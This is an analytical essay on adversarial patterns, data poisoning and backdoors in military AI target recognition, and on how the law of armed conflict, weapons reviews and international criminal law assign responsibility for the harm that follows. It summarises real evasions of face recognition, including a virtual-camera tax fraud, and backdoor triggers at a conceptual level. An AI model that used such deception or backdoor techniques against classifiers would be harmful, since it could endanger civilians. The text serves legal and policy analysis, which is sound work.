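Recognising a face at a passport gate is easier than finding a truck from the air. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that ran Maven's vision models, said that a face fills about 80 percent of the camera's view at the gate, while his analysts' targets fill a tiny fraction of the view they work with. Criminals have nevertheless defeated face recognition using simpler methods than a computed pattern.

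The best-documented case is a fraud against a Chinese tax system. AVID (2023), the AI Vulnerability Database, reports that two people began the scheme in 2018, set up a shell company, sent invoices through the tax system and collected $77 million. The case is also in ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of attacks on AI systems. A copy of that record, PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, says that the fraudsters used a virtual camera app to feed the software a generated video in place of a live picture, which let them pass as their victims.

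MITRE (2023) calls this an adversarial attack, and AVID files it under "Adversarial Example". The label is misleading if it suggests a pattern that exploits a model's gradients. The software matched a likeness of the victim to the victim, and the system failed to ensure that a live person was in front of the camera. A classifier perfectly resistant to small pixel changes could have made the same mistake.

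Other cases in the collection are tests. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* records an exercise in which MITRE's own red team used a physical attack to make a commercial service misidentify a face. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) describes a newer entry, in which staff of the biometrics company iProov used face-swap video to beat remote identity checks in a test environment.

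One of these three cases was a real crime, and it used fake video. The only one that resembles the laboratory attacks was an exercise. Three cases are too few to estimate a general rate. An early version of MITRE's list, which survives as Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, has 11 entries, and only two, the tax fraud and the red-team exercise, have titles about deceiving face recognition. The closest thing to crafted images in real use is the set of altered phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues report.

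Collections of this kind probably miss many successful evasions. The tax fraud left invoices and a large loss, which gave someone a reason to investigate. A car that a roadside camera fails to detect leaves no record, and neither does a truck that a drone's software misses, unless someone keeps the video and reviews it.

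## Whether the deceiver or the deployer is the attacker under the law of armed conflict

Stripes that stop a drone from recognising a truck protect the driver and seldom endanger anyone else. But a pattern that makes the drone's software label a bus "tank" can lead the drone to kill the passengers, although whoever painted the pattern never fired a weapon. The law of armed conflict places its strictest duties towards civilians on the party that carries out an attack, so it matters whether that party is the drone's deployer or the adversary who made the pattern. No treaty deals with such patterns specifically, so lawyers reason from older rules on deception and expert manuals on hacking, and they reach different answers.

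### What an attacker owes civilians

Additional Protocol I gives an attacker three main duties. Distinction requires the attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances of the moment.

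Lawyers generally judge compliance by what the attacker knew or should have known beforehand. Maxime Nijs's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026) describes drones aimed at a military headquarters, one of which hits an apartment building after the enemy jams its navigation. The side that launched the drones has not breached the rule of distinction just because one went astray. But an attacker who honestly believes a target is lawful must still check it carefully. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 27*, which analyses hypothetical missile strikes, finds that a state may breach its duty to verify targets if it relies on flawed intelligence when it had the means to do better.

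A party whose operation is not an attack still has to respect the basic rule of distinction, take constant care to spare civilians, and protect those under its control from the dangers of military operations, but it does not have to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, warns that each side may call the other the attacker, so that neither weighs that harm.

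### Deception as a lawful ruse

The Protocol permits ruses of war, deceptions that mislead the enemy without breaking any other rule. Armed forces have long used smoke against laser-guided bombs, thermal camouflage against infrared cameras, and jamming against radar. Kwik notes that an expert manual on air and missile warfare lists false electronic, optical or acoustic signals among lawful ruses, which fits adversarial patterns well. Russia's striped trucks are clearly a lawful ruse, whether or not the stripes work.

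On this default view, the deployer remains the attacker whatever the enemy deceives its weapon into hitting, just as the side that drops a bomb remains the attacker when enemy misdirection makes it miss. The deployer chose to use the weapon and has to expect the enemy to try to fool it. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, goes further and believes, as Kwik reports, that deployers must do everything feasible to keep their systems robust against known kinds of interference that would make them indiscriminate, meaning unable to distinguish military targets from civilians.

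The default view works less well if the deployer cannot notice the deception. A tank crew that receives a false radio order to fire on its own side has a chance to recognise the trick, and most people would blame the crew for obeying. A deployer whose classifier is fooled by an adversarial pattern may have no such chance. The adversary may then be the only party that knows civilians are in danger, yet under the default view it has no duty to weigh that danger.

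### Control and the parry

The Oslo Manual is a non-binding set of rules that a group of legal experts published in 2020. Under Rule 45, a person who seizes control of a weapon system becomes responsible for how it is used afterwards, according to the degree and duration of that control. A hacker who takes over a drone and fires its missile therefore has an attacker's duties.

A pattern rarely gives anyone that much control, but the commentary to the rule also covers hackers who only interfere with a weapon. It describes three situations:

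- The hacker knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon strike a target, or a category of targets, of the hacker's choice. The hacker is responsible for the consequences.
- The hacker intends the weapon to hit civilians or other protected persons or objects, or to strike indiscriminately. The hacker is again responsible.
- The hacker foreseeably makes the enemy's attacks indiscriminate but does not intend this. The hacker has probably breached the duty of constant care and the duty to protect civilians from military operations. Kwik infers that the deployer remains the attacker.

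If two sides are fighting for control of a weapon and it crashes among civilians, the experts say it may be impossible to hold either side responsible.

Boothby calls it a "parry" when a defender redirects violence away from its intended object without choosing a new one. In his view, the defender does not become the attacker, because they are not using the enemy's munition as their own weapon. If jamming makes a missile miss a barracks and land somewhere unpredictable, the side that fired it remains the attacker, but a defender who steers the missile into a chosen building becomes the attacker.

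Both approaches depend heavily on what the defender wanted. Two defenders could use the same device and foresee the same civilian deaths, yet have different legal duties because only one wanted the deaths. Boothby concedes that this intent is likely to be hard to establish.

### Kwik's five strategies

Kwik bases his framework on the effects of a deception. Like computer code, a printed sticker is not violent, but lawyers widely accept that a cyber operation is an attack if those conducting it can reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, several states, including Denmark, Norway and the United States, also count foreseeable indirect effects, such as the deaths of intensive-care patients after a cyber operation cuts a hospital's electricity. Counting unforeseeable effects would make people attackers for results they could not have predicted.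 Kwik therefore asks what the adversary intended and what harm it could foresee.

He distinguishes five strategies by the adversary's goal. In his table, "knowingly" means that the adversary is virtually certain of the harm, and "recklessly" means that it suspects the harm with high probability.

| Strategy | What the adversary wants | State of mind about harm | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
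| Military false positive | The weapon fires on the deployer's own forces | Purposeful towards the deployer; knowing, reckless or neither towards civilians | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The weapon fires on civilians | Purposeful towards civilians; knowing, reckless or neither towards the deployer | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | The weapon wastes its fire on anything else | Knowing, reckless or neither | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
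| False negative | The weapon ignores the adversary's forces | No harm in mind | Normally not |
| Random loss of accuracy | The weapon makes more errors of any kind | Reckless or neither | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

In a military false positive, the adversary might make an autonomous system mistake the deployer's own tanks for enemy tanks. The adversary may lawfully destroy those tanks, but it then has all of an attacker's duties towards civilians near them. For instance, it may have to wait until few civilians are nearby to trigger the error.

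A deceiver who tricks a classifier into mistaking civilians for military targets intends the civilians to be killed. A weaker side might want this because an occupier whose guns shoot villagers loses local support and may have to withdraw every gun of that type. Deliberately attacking civilians breaches Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I and may be a war crime.

An adversary using an agnostic false positive does not care whether the weapon hits a bus, a barrel or a tree, as long as it misses the adversary's own column. Kwik gives the example of false British intelligence reports in the Second World War, which led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain presumably wanted to protect the real targets, not to destroy homes. In Kwik's view, it does not matter that the adversary cannot predict whether the weapon will hit soldiers or civilians, because foreseeable harm to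 either is enough.

False negatives make a weapon less violent, so Kwik normally does not count them as attacks. He accepts that a broader reading of "attack" could include a deception that seriously damages the deployer's military operations. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 15* shows why someone might prefer that reading. In this hypothetical, false data in a hacked tracking system leads pilots to suspend an air strike, and the troops who called for it suffer heavy casualties. Even on the broader reading, the deceiver could usually comply with an attacker's duties easily, because hiding one's own soldiers adds little risk for civilians.

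Reducing a classifier's accuracy at random is technically easier than making it produce a chosen error, and it may be enough to make the deployer stop trusting the system and withdraw it. Whether it is an attack depends on the setting. If the adversary degrades the classifier in a gun that protects convoys against ambushes, and the errors occur in cities, the adversary can expect the gun to shoot civilians. If the adversary has no idea where the weapon will be used, the harm may be too uncertain to foresee.

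Kwik agrees with the Oslo Manual that an adversary who chooses the target or wants civilians hit is the attacker. If the adversary only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the manual treats the deployer as the attacker, while Kwik treats the adversary as the attacker. His main reason is practical. Even a careful deployer often cannot detect an adversarial pattern until the weapon misfires, so only the adversary can weigh the danger beforehand. He also finds it odd to decide who has an attacker's duties by separating intention from foresight, a distinction more familiar from criminal law.

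The framework is less clear about an adversary who never considered the risk. Kwik calls the adversary's mental state the dominant condition, but for the uncertain strategies he asks whether harm was "reasonably foreseeable". A careless adversary might not foresee harm that any competent officer would have expected. The foreseeability test would make that adversary the attacker, and it protects civilians better because ignorance is no defence.

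### Poisoning and backdoors

Kwik treats corrupted training data differently from a printed pattern because more time usually passes before anyone is hurt. Suppose the adversary poisons a model so that it becomes overconfident and the weapon fires too readily, but the deployer does not plan to use the weapon until next month. The adversary does not know where the weapon will operate, who will be nearby or whether the deployer will use it at all. Kwik considers it unreasonable to demand a proportionality assessment for such a hypothetical use, although the poisoning may still breach the duty of constant care. The delay also gives the deployer time to find the fault.

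A backdoor is more likely to be an attack because the adversary can decide when the error occurs by showing the model a trigger. The trigger can be as small as a single added pixel, which made a classifier read any handwritten digit as an 8 in one experiment Kwik cites. An adversary who shows the trigger to an armed system can see or find out who is in the line of fire, so an assessment is possible. One trigger may affect every weapon that runs the same model.

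The delay matters only because it usually makes the harm harder to predict. If the adversary knows that the poisoned guns will guard a particular market next month, it can foresee much more than in Kwik's example, and the poisoning could be an attack under his criterion. A backdoor also weakens the case against the deployer, whose engineers may test the weapon carefully and approve it in good faith because the trigger never appears in the tests.

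### The bags at the market

In his article, Kwik imagines an adversary who hands out bags at a market, printed with a pattern that an automatic gun mistakes for a weapon, so that the gun shoots villagers. *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024) develops the idea with turtle figurines, based on the printed turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle. In this version, the villagers live under occupation, and the occupier's sentry guns had never mistaken them for soldiers until then. Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles was itself an attack, carried out through the occupier's guns, because the adversary wanted the villagers shot.

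Suppose the objects are bags and the guns misclassify them as rifles. The cases in the table differ in what the adversary wanted and knew. The top row follows Kwik's own verdict, and the other answers apply each view to new facts.

| The adversary's plan | Default ruse view | Oslo Manual | Boothby's parry | Kwik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands out bags so that the guns shoot shoppers | Deployer's attack, but not a lawful ruse | Adversary's attack | Adversary's attack | Adversary's attack |
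| Hands out bags to draw fire from its soldiers, knowing that shoppers will carry them | Deployer's attack | Probably the adversary's attack | Probably the adversary's attack | Adversary's attack |
| Leaves bags outside town to waste ammunition, suspecting that some will reach the market | Deployer's attack | Deployer's attack | Deployer's attack | Adversary's attack if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
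| Hangs bags in an empty field, with no reason to expect anyone to take them | Deployer's attack | Deployer's attack | Deployer's attack | Deployer's attack |

The adversary who hands out bags to protect its soldiers chose what the guns would fire at, namely anyone carrying a bag. That looks like the "category of targets" in the Oslo Manual and goes beyond pushing violence away from a barracks, which weakens any claim that handing out the bags was a mere parry. The adversary who leaves bags outside town has a better claim to have only parried, because it did not choose where the bags would end up. On the Oslo Manual's approach, it may still have breached its duty of constant care, but it did not have to assess proportionality.

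The deployer's ability to detect the deception affects its own fault more than it affects who the attacker is. Suppose the pattern is invisible to people, the guns have passed thorough tests, and nothing has gone wrong before. On the default view the deployer is the attacker, but it may have taken every feasible precaution and so breached no duty. If the adversary left the bags outside town, nobody has failed in an attacker's duty, even though the adversary suspected that shoppers would die. Kwik's approach closes this gap by requiring the adversary to assess the danger before it leaves the bags.

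Now suppose a gun had aimed at a patterned bag the week before, its log recorded the error, and the deployer left the guns running without investigating. On the default view, the deployer breached its duty to take precautions. On Kwik's view, the adversary is still the attacker, but the deployer also failed to take constant care. If an operator can switch off the guns after the first shoppers are shot and does not, a court could treat the later shots as the deployer's own indiscriminate attack, whatever it decides about the first ones.

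Technical evidence also affects whether the harm was foreseeable. Published attacks on road signs worked in only 2 of 30 combinations on cars whose software the attackers had not seen. If an adversary had about the same chance of fooling an unfamiliar gun, it might expect a 7 percent risk of a massacre. If ten people would die when the pattern worked, the expected number of deaths would be 0.7. That is a serious risk, although the adversary could truthfully say that it expected the bags to do nothing. Kwik admits that the level of certainty the law requires is hard to pinpoint.

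An adversary that has tested its pattern on a captured gun has a weaker claim that the harm was unforeseeable, even if the pattern has a low success rate per frame. Suppose it works in only 2 percent of frames, and the gun checks ten frames a second. If frames were independent, the chance of at least one false "rifle" in ten seconds would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Assuming independence probably overstates the risk.

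### What each side still owes

The side that is not the attacker still has its other duties. If the deployer is the attacker, the adversary must still not use a pattern that will obviously make a weapon attack indiscriminately in a crowded street. If the adversary is the attacker, the deployer must still monitor its weapons, intervene when they endanger civilians, and make them as resistant to deception as is feasible. Kwik limits this to deceptions that the deployer can foresee and identify. Checks for such deceptions should begin with the weapons review.

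Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. Likewise, an army that uses civilians as human shields breaks the law, but its opponent still may not launch a disproportionate attack. A deployer that learns of the patterned bags therefore can't keep firing and blame the adversary for the deaths.

Both sides can also be attackers, each with an attacker's duties for its own operation. In Nijs's example, one side attacks a headquarters with drones, and the other attacks the drones by jamming them. He concludes that the jamming side has to weigh the civilian harm it expects from falling drones and consider alternatives, such as shooting them down, if those would be safer and feasible.

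Nijs also concludes that if the jamming is a separate attack, the side that launched the drones does not have to count the harm caused by the jamming in its own proportionality assessment. It does have to lower the advantage it expects, since jamming means fewer drones will reach the target, and a smaller advantage justifies less civilian harm. A deployer that knows its weapons are easy to deceive could still welcome the exclusion, because the deaths would count against the enemy instead. But Nijs notes that a deployer which ignores known jamming and fails to protect its weapons may itself breach the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

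### Soldiers labelled as civilians or medics

A pattern that hides soldiers from a weapon resembles camouflage, which is lawful, but one that makes the weapon label them "civilian" or "medic" may be perfidy. Perfidy is a deception in which one side invites the other to trust in the law's protection, intending to betray that trust. The Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. Special rules protect the red cross and similar emblems, and inflicting harm by abusing them is a war crime. Kwik also discusses "simple perfidy", in which the deception brings a military benefit but nobody is killed, injured or captured as a result.

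Kwik imagines soldiers whose patterned sunglasses make an autonomous tank classify them as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross. They walk up to the tank and destroy it. It is uncertain whether this is perfidy, because the soldiers deceived the tank, while the treaty refers to gaining the confidence of an adversary, which here means the deployer. One could argue that the tank is an extension of the deployer's will, so the soldiers deceived the deployer too. Kwik prefers to read the rule as referring to a human being, since a machine only follows its programming. He thinks the case for perfidy is stronger if an operator cancels a strike because the screen shows "medic".

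On his reading, the same sunglasses might be perfidious against a tank with an operator and lawful against one without, so the rule would protect less as weapons became more automated. Deployers who learned that enemies often forged the label "medic" would have reason to stop relying on it, which would put real medics in danger. The ban on perfidy exists to prevent that kind of distrust, which is a reason to apply it to machines as well.

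The adversary may not know which label its pattern produces, because it usually cannot see the output of the enemy's software. Kwik suggests that an intention to abuse the law is easier to establish if the adversary deliberately forces a protected label than if it only wants to avoid the label "soldier". Whether the adversary can plausibly claim ignorance depends on the model's labels. If the only labels for a person are "soldier" and "civilian", an adversary who knows this and suppresses the first must know that it is producing the second.

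Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a weapon detect dozens of civilians around an arms depot and so cancel a strike as disproportionate. This looks like human shielding, but no real civilians are in danger. His first instinct is that it is not shielding, just as spreading a false rumour that families lived next to the depot would not be. He accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

### Objections to a foreseeability test

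Nijs rejects the parry argument. In his view, jamming a drone can be an attack even if the defender does not control where it lands, because reasonably foreseeable harm is enough. His example is an easier case than the market, however, because the jamming is likely to crash enemy drones, destroying military equipment as well as endangering civilians, while the patterned bags leave the guns undamaged and harm only shoppers.

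That difference matters because Article 49(1) defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary". Under the Cyber Law Toolkit's reading, a state carries out an attack if it redirects a missile onto civilians under the enemy's control, but not if it redirects the missile onto civilians under its own control, however clearly it foresaw the deaths. In the second case, the state may still have breached its duty to protect those civilians and their right to life under human rights law. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (van Benthem, 2021) also distinguishes these cases and classifies sending a missile back at the enemy as an attack.

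On this reading, whether handing out the bags in the market example is an attack could depend on which side holds the town. In the occupied town, the shoppers are under the deployer's control, so it could be an attack. It would not be one if the adversary handed out the same bags in a town it held itself and the deployer's drones fired on the shoppers there. The British false reports would not be an attack either, because the bombs fell on British homes. Kwik's framework does not distinguish between the two towns, so anyone who adopts it has to explain why violence against a party's own population is violence "against the adversary".

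The opposite worry is that the test is too demanding for defenders. A commander who has seconds to jam a missile may foresee that it will fall somewhere harmful without knowing where. Boothby's parry lets the commander act without an attacker's duties, while Kwik and Nijs require a proportionality assessment. But the law requires only what is feasible in those seconds, and defenders who shoot missiles down already face the same problem with debris.

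Foreseeability can also increase with experience. In March 2026 several Ukrainian drones strayed into the Baltic states, probably because of Russian electronic warfare, and in May another exploded at an oil storage site in Latvia. Some commentators suggest that jamming left that drone to rely on onboard AI, which may have mistaken the site for a similar Russian one. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* argues that the March incidents should have alerted Russian operators to the risk. The article concerns neutrality and the ban on the use of force between states, not the definition of attack. It concludes that foreseeability is enough for a breach of neutrality in this case, but that the ban on force applies only if the force was aimed at the other state, or at least if the operators wilfully disregarded the danger.

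Proof is also difficult, because an adversary can remove a pattern after it has worked and claim it foresaw nothing. Kwik would infer the adversary's state of mind from the technique. A backdoor that makes a gun fire at one chosen moment is strong evidence that somebody wanted that result, while a general loss of accuracy is not. The deployer usually holds the logs needed to tell the two apart and has an interest in blaming the enemy. Kwik replies that his framework is mainly for parties who want to obey the law and need to know their duties before they act. It may serve those parties well without settling disputes after a strike.

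Boothby returned to the problem in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, August 2026), which he calls preliminary. He still sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy weapon and uses it to cause harm. He finds it difficult to call mere deflection an attack, but makes this conditional on others agreeing with his interpretation. He expects the many cases between these two to be hard to classify. A misleading pattern is often one of them, since it can determine what a weapon fires at without giving anyone control of the weapon.

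Kwik also asks who committed the crime if an attack kills civilians, the person who fired the weapon or the person who interfered with its AI. In the most difficult case he raises, one side's AI selects the target, the other side's AI interferes and causes the weapon to hit civilians, and perhaps nobody on either side foresaw those victims. He finds a similar problem with decentralised drone swarms, where a few false messages could have effects that neither side can predict. He concedes that such cases are hard to fit into his framework, because a test of foreseeable harm gives no clear answer if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

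## Responsibility of states, commanders and developers

Which side is the attacker determines what each side owed civilians, but not who is responsible for a breach. If a drone kills the passengers of a bus that its software labelled a tank, a prosecutor might investigate the commander who fielded the detector, the operator who approved its label, and the developer who never tested it against an informed adversary. The deployer's state can be responsible even if all three committed no crime.

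### State responsibility without a guilty mind

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, codified the general rules of state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Armed forces are organs of the state, so soldiers' conduct on duty is attributable to the state even if they exceed their orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I goes further and makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces.

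The state acts through the people who bought the detector, launched the drone and approved the strike, so attributing the strike to the state requires no separate rule for the drone's software. The air force's decision to rely on a detector built by a private company is state conduct, although the company's work in building it usually is not.

The Commission's rules add no general requirement of fault, so whether intention or knowledge matters depends on the obligation. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target sets an objective standard. If the air force's test engineers had found that roof patterns fool the detector but never told the units that use it, the state could have breached this duty even if the operator and the commander acted in good faith. This is because it was practicable to pass on the warning or require a second sensor.

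States are not responsible for every mistake. If the air force tested the detector thoroughly and a new pattern still deceived both the software and a careful operator, the state may have taken every feasible precaution. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable error about a target can still breach the rule of distinction. In a 2024 report on the law of armed conflict, the International Committee of the Red Cross wrote that targeting mistakes with horrific civilian death tolls happen much too often, and that apologies fall well short of what the law requires.

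If the enemy who made the pattern also broke the law, each state is responsible for its own breach. Enforcement is weak in either case, because an international court can usually hear a claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

### What a weapons review could demand

A state can find such weaknesses before it uses a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not prescribe a test or require outside inspection, and few states publish their reviews. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

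Reviewers usually consider how a state expects to use a weapon, not every conceivable misuse. Expected use includes use against an enemy who tries to deceive the weapon, since ruses are lawful and common. A detector that adversarial patterns can fool is not automatically unlawful, because a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if nobody can direct it at a specific military target. A reviewer could approve the detector for use against ships on the open sea but not for use in towns.

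The difficulty is that tests cover only the attacks the testers thought of. If a detector makes no mistakes on 300 printed patterns, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 1.0 percent

That limit applies only to patterns drawn at random from the same source as the 300. An enemy will look for a pattern that works, and that pattern's success rate could be far higher.

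| Evidence a reviewer could ask for | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Results against published attacks | Whether the detector fails a minimum test | Attacks designed for this detector |
| Adaptive attacks by outsiders with full access | How well the detector resists skilled people who know its design | Methods that nobody has tried |
| A certificate against patches of a stated size | That no single patch of that size can defeat the detector on the certified images | Larger patterns, several patterns, and images without a certificate |
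| Trials with printed patterns at operational heights | Whether the effect survives the camera, the distance and the light | Other terrain, weather and vehicles |

A reviewer concerned with civilians should look first at false positives, which RAND left out of its study. The reviewer could also make approval subject to conditions that do not depend on predicting the right attack. For example, approval might lapse when developers retrain the model or when a log records a false target that nobody can explain.

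### Directive 3000.09 and a British rule

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon directive 3000.09. In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense wrote that testing "will ensure" that these weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. In the current public text, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the department replaced this with "sufficient confidence" that they work against adversaries taking "realistic and practicable countermeasures".

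The newer wording is more accurate, since no test can ensure such a result. But it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient and which countermeasures are realistic. A tester might reasonably exclude an enemy who has stolen the model's weights, but it would be much harder to justify excluding a printed pattern, which anyone can make.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the other requirements. Designers must make the weapon robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. If the weapon cannot stay within the commander's limits on time and place, it must end the engagement or request operator input. Any change to its operating state, for instance through machine learning, requires new testing, so an army that retrains its model every week to keep up with changes in enemy paint patterns would have to test it every week.

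Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the department must notify Congress. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean a person controls the weapon by hand.

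The directive covers only weapons, so software that just recommends targets to staff may not have to pass its tests, although a wrong recommendation can lead to the same strike.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists robust and controllable systems and clear lines of accountability among the memorandum's aims. The 90 days ran out in early September. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on The Washington Post, noted that the new version was still not public at the end of that month. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it kept the clause about adaptive adversaries.

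Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the defense secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would prevent enemy manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. He feared that an enemy might provoke such an incident so that an allied country would restrict US bases or flights. Kwik describes much the same motive for tricking a weapon into firing on civilians.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's review into law, require the military to keep records of target selection, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The military could use the repository to warn every unit after the first false target. However, the Pentagon office that would check performance against adaptive adversaries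 faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports ten officials' answers to a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Each official was working on a different military AI project. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Without monitoring, a unit could miss the first sign that an enemy has learned to fool its detector. Ten projects are too few to represent the more than 300 under way, and the published answers don't specify whether the risks included such deception.

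Reviewers may also have less time. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the required information. A lawyer can read a good test report in that time, but if the report lacks an adaptive attack, experts may need weeks to carry one out.

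JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. One of them requires AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The directive covers military AI in general, including software that only gives advice. Neither the British nor the American directive sets a numerical threshold for resistance to adversarial attacks.

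### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

A prosecutor must prove more than a failed precaution. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the ICC's appeals judges interpreted those words to mean virtual certainty.

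The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. An operator who sincerely believes that a bus is a tank commits neither crime. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it means that the person lacked the required intent or knowledge.

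Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. The drafters of the Statute considered including it in Article 30 but left it out. Many civil-law countries have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, for a person who foresees a possible result and accepts it. ICC judges applied that concept in a preliminary ruling in 2007, but a different panel rejected it in 2009. The later requirement of virtual certainty largely excludes it.

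Other courts have been less strict. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. It held that the word "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I includes reckless attacks on civilians. National courts can apply their own standards, and military law often punishes negligence as a breach of duty.

Command responsibility has a lower mental threshold. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This rule applies only if someone in those forces committed a crime. A detector can't commit one, so the commander isn't liable under Article 28 if every person involved made an honest mistake.

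### The commander, the operator and the developer

Suppose a commander knows that roof patterns easily deceive the detector and fields it anyway. If each strike has a 1 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle for this reason, and the strikes are independent, the chance of at least one such error in 300 strikes is

1 − 0.99^300 = 95 percent

The commander can be almost certain that the campaign will kill civilians by mistake, even though the detector will probably be right in any single strike. Since a court tries individual attacks, near-certainty about the whole campaign may not satisfy Article 30. The case changes if the commander learns that patterned buses are using a particular road that day and sends the drones there anyway.

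The operator's responsibility depends on what was on the screen. An operator who sees schoolchildren boarding a vehicle labelled a tank and still approves the strike knows that the target is civilian. But if, like the officer in Kraus's account, the operator approves a long series of labels within seconds, they may never form a belief about any of them. Approving labels this way could be reckless, and it may breach the rule in Article 50 of the Protocol that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but it is probably not a war crime under the ICC's usual standard.

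Operators may also lose the chance to approve each strike. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that a US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A monitor's offence would usually be a failure to intervene. If the monitor had only seconds to act, that is harder to prove than a wrong approval.

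The developer who omitted adaptive testing is the least directly involved in the strike. To convict someone of assisting a crime, the ICC has to find that they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a developer who only wanted to save time or money did not have that purpose. A developer who planted a backdoor so that a gun would shoot civilians did have that purpose, and could be liable for using an unwitting operator to commit the crime.

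| Person | Under the ICC's usual standard | If recklessness were enough |
|---|---|---|
| Commander who fields a detector known to be easy to deceive | Guilty only if virtually certain that the attack in question would hit civilians | Probably guilty if the risk was serious and unjustified |
| Operator who approves a false "tank" | Not guilty if the belief was genuine | Guilty only if they noticed a serious risk of error and ignored it |
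| Developer who omitted adaptive testing | Not guilty | Guilty only if they knew of the danger and were closely enough connected to the attack |

The standard matters most for the commander. Under both standards, the developer also gains from not testing, because it can then deny having known about a weakness. A rule requiring adaptive tests would remove this advantage, since omitting them would itself be a breach.

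### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have argued that the trouble goes deeper than the wording of a treaty. Andreas Matthias gave the responsibility gap its name in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Together, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it to a sufficient degree.
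2. The behaviour of a learning machine depends on its experience as well as on its makers' instructions, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully foresee or control it.
3. For some of the harm such machines do, nobody therefore meets the condition in the first premise.
4. A war is fought justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
5. Armies should therefore not use weapons of this kind.

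Matthias supplied the first three steps and concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the responsibility gap. Sparrow supplied the last two and reached the gap by elimination. He argued that the programmer is not responsible if users knew the system's limits, or if the system's choices go beyond what the programmer could predict. He also argued that the commander is not responsible, because orders do not determine what an autonomous weapon chooses to do, and that punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer.

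The second premise only partly fits today's target recognition. Developers normally fix a detector's weights before a mission, so it does not learn in flight and gives the same answer every time for a given image. Its errors are still hard to foresee because nobody can check every possible image. Sparrow was mainly concerned with much more independent machines that would act for their own reasons.

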